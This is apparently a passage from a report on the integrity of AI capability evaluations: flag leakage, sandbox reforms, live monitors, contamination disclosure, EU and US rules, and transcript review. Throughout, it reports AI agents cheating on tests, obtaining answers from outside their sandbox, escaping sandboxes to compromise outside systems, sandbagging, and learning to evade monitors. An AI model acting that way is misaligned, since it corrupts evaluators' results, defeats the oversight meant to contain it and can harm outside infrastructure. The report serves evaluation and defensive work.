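In hacking tests, the evaluator can generate a new random flag for every run. An agent that submits another run's flag must have received it from outside its own sandbox. ExploitGym's flags were weaker evidence because, according to Angulo and colleagues, anyone could work out how to generate them from the benchmark's published code. A correct flag therefore didn't prove that the agent had carried out the attack.

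Evaluators should run the intended solution in the actual test environment before any agent sees the task. This removes one motive for cheating and reduces the amount of suspicious activity reviewers have to sort through. Faulty tasks seem to be common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Those were training environments, so the rate for tests may differ.

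A verified solution also helps reviewers. CAISI found that its reviewer models identified shortcuts more reliably when they had the official fix or a written solution. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers provide this material in a standard format but consider releasing it only on request, because publishing it could leak the answers.

Live monitors can stop a run before an agent does damage or alters the records, but they can also change the score. If a monitor wrongly stops 2% of runs and the evaluator counts them as failures, the score can fall by up to 2 percentage points. Developers have to be careful about using a monitor in training, because the model may learn to evade it. Anthropic modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

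### The reforms after summer 2026

The three organisations announced a mixture of controls and detection:

| | Controls | Detection | Evidence in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger sandboxes, two layers of network limits, removal of the shared package server | Monitoring of reasoning and actions, tripwires, round-the-clock alerts | Replays of the July incident |
| Anthropic | Stronger sandboxes, checks before each test, a live monitor that blocks actions | Automated review of transcripts | A search of recent internal tests |
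| UK AISI | Tighter limits on internet access, checks that tasks are solvable | Live monitoring, which may also block actions, and an audit of past tests | None in its incident report |

OpenAI is placing one set of network limits around each sandbox and another around the wider computing cluster, so an agent that gets past one still faces the other. It is also preventing programs from changing their own network limits. Of these reforms, the two sets of limits most directly address the problem of layers failing together, although they could still share a weakness, such as a faulty configuration tool.

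OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. In June, its staff saw signs of trouble and let the run continue. Under the new rules, staff who respond to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is still working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test try to escape the sandbox before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. This tests the sandbox against the model it has to contain, but a short trial can easily miss a rare escape, so Anthropic recommends testing at length. If a model escapes in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs has a 99% chance of including at least one escape.

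Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement of this kind may have encouraged its models to treat real systems as simulated. The change takes no extra work, and an instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured.

UK AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking tests. Its other evaluations already used finer network controls. The new live monitoring should mean that the institute no longer has to rely on a general security alert, but how well it works will depend on how well it recognises actions outside the task's limits.

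OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from replaying the July incident. The company found that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. In preliminary experiments, using that product's instructions and harness also cut the rate at which models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The results are encouraging, but the company already knew what had gone wrong, and replays of bad runs can't show how often a monitor would interrupt honest ones.

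Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none that led them to compromise outside systems. This is reassuring about those sandboxes, to the extent that the monitors can be trusted.

Human checks have also let problems through. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. Simple measures, such as deleting answers from the sandbox, still have the best support because evaluators have measured their effect on scores.

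### What evaluators disclose

Angulo and colleagues propose a form that accompanies each score and has four fields:

- results for different groups of tasks
- the harness, budget and number of attempts
- the status of each of the five types of contamination
- whether others can generate new versions of the test

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The form includes "unknown" because outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, and leaving it out would encourage them to guess. An evaluator who enters "unknown" should explain whether nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential.

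For answer retrieval, if an agent could conceivably break out of the sandbox, the evaluator can enter "controlled" only after monitoring the sandbox's boundary. In one of the paper's examples, the network was off and somebody had reviewed the transcripts, but nobody had monitored the boundary, so the correct entry is "unknown".

To see what evaluators already disclose, the researchers audited 38 documents: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who hadn't helped design the scheme looked at the first capability score in each document. Only 5% of documents fully addressed direct contamination. Of the 21 documents where the model had some way to acquire answers during the run, only one (5%) fully addressed that possibility. No document covered all five types, and no system card got full marks on any part of the form.

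A clear statement that the network was off was enough for full marks on acquired contamination. But the coders ignored anything a document said only about its other tests, which puts system cards that cover dozens of evaluations at a disadvantage. An evaluator may also have used a control without mentioning it, so the audit measures disclosure and can't show how well the tests were run.

The coders often disagreed. The paper measures their agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The basic version is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the 29 documents used for this comparison, the values for the eight parts of the coding form ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder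 coded some documents again, agreement with their earlier answers was 0.84.

Some of the low kappa values are misleading. If two coders each mark a control as absent 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of documents by chance, so even 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero. This explains the zeros for derivative and distributional contamination, which documents rarely mention, but not the result for acquired contamination, where the coders agreed only 55% of the time and often differed over whether the question applied.

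The 5% figure for acquired contamination could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements. The finding that no document covered all five types is much firmer, because no document would get full marks for derivative contamination however the disagreements were resolved.

Evaluators know what they did, so they might complete the form more consistently than outsiders can code a finished document, but nobody has tested this. The form also has no field for the security of the grader and no way to confirm that its entries are true.

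### What rules and standards require

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signatories must use techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". They must also match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model.

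The appendix on evaluations doesn't mention contamination or cheating by name. A score inflated by leaked answers would presumably fail the requirement for internal validity, but the text is far more explicit about scores that are too low, which suits tests of dangerous abilities. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the Code also requires safety margins when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company whose test gives a range of 50% to 70% could meet this requirement by planning for at least 70%.

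Other duties support the controls described earlier. Companies may not store or analyse inputs and outputs from outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' "express permission", which gives secret test questions some legal protection. A separate appendix on security calls for sandboxes around models, intrusion detection and a team to respond to alerts.

The American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March. CAISI described the contents as "preliminary best practices". In earlier, more specific advice on cheating, CAISI tells evaluators to enforce the rules stated in their prompts, so that models "cannot get higher scores by choosing to ignore them".

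The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. It recommends keeping complete logs of the tested model and any model used as a judge, along with the software version and settings. It covers both approaches by also recommending sandboxing and turning off unnecessary internet access during the test, and scanning transcripts for cheating afterward. If a model mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this alongside the score.

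*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Readers score a developer's report 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. According to Angulo and colleagues, the criteria cover details such as prompts, tools, the number of runs and confidence intervals, but not contamination. A report could therefore get full marks without stating whether the model had seen the answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

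None of these documents provides a complete template for reporting both approaches. For an imaginary coding test with 500 runs, a useful report might include the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controls | Network off, later versions of the code deleted, grader on a separate machine |
| Check of the controls | Intended solutions worked on every task; the network log showed no forbidden connections |
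| Training contamination | Unknown, because the developer didn't share its training data |
| Runs stopped by the live monitor | 12 |
| Passes that involved confirmed cheating | 6 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | Caught 40 of 50 known cheats in similar transcripts |
| Hidden ability | No further training, so the score may be too low |
| Score | 62.0% if cheated and stopped runs count as failures, 65.6% if they count as passes |

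The reviewer's accuracy matters because readers can use it to estimate how much cheating the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches 80% of cheats and has found six, the real total is probably seven or eight.

### What an evaluator can do in ten days

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most evaluations. METR had ten for Claude Mythos 5.1. An evaluator can combine the two approaches in that time if most of the controls are ready in advance. Evaluators can clean the sandbox, protect the grader and run the intended solutions without the new model. They can also use an older model to search for weaknesses in the sandbox, although the new one may find more.

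Double-blind testing is unrealistic on this schedule unless the legal agreements and software are already in place. A thorough search for sandbagging is also difficult, as UK AISI's auditing game showed. Training the model on a few correct answers is more practical, if the developer allows it.

The Network advises evaluators to start with a few small runs once the model arrives, to check that the test works and the logs are complete. This can save them from repeating thousands of runs. Automated review can then begin while the main test is still running.

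Human checking takes longer than automated review. If a test produces 5,000 transcripts and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the automated reviewer flags 3%, checking those 150 would take 50 hours, which three people could finish in about two days. Better controls reduce the work further by leaving fewer cheats to find.

The Network acknowledges that it is an open question what evaluators with limited resources should do first. Controls and secure logs seem the better priority, because reviewers can return to an intact transcript after the model's release but can't recover evidence that nobody recorded. Transcripts of passes on the hardest tasks deserve review first if those passes could push the model over a safety threshold. If 40 passes out of 500 runs are still unreviewed when the model is released, the evaluator can publish the score with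 a warning that reviewing them could lower it by up to 8 percentage points.
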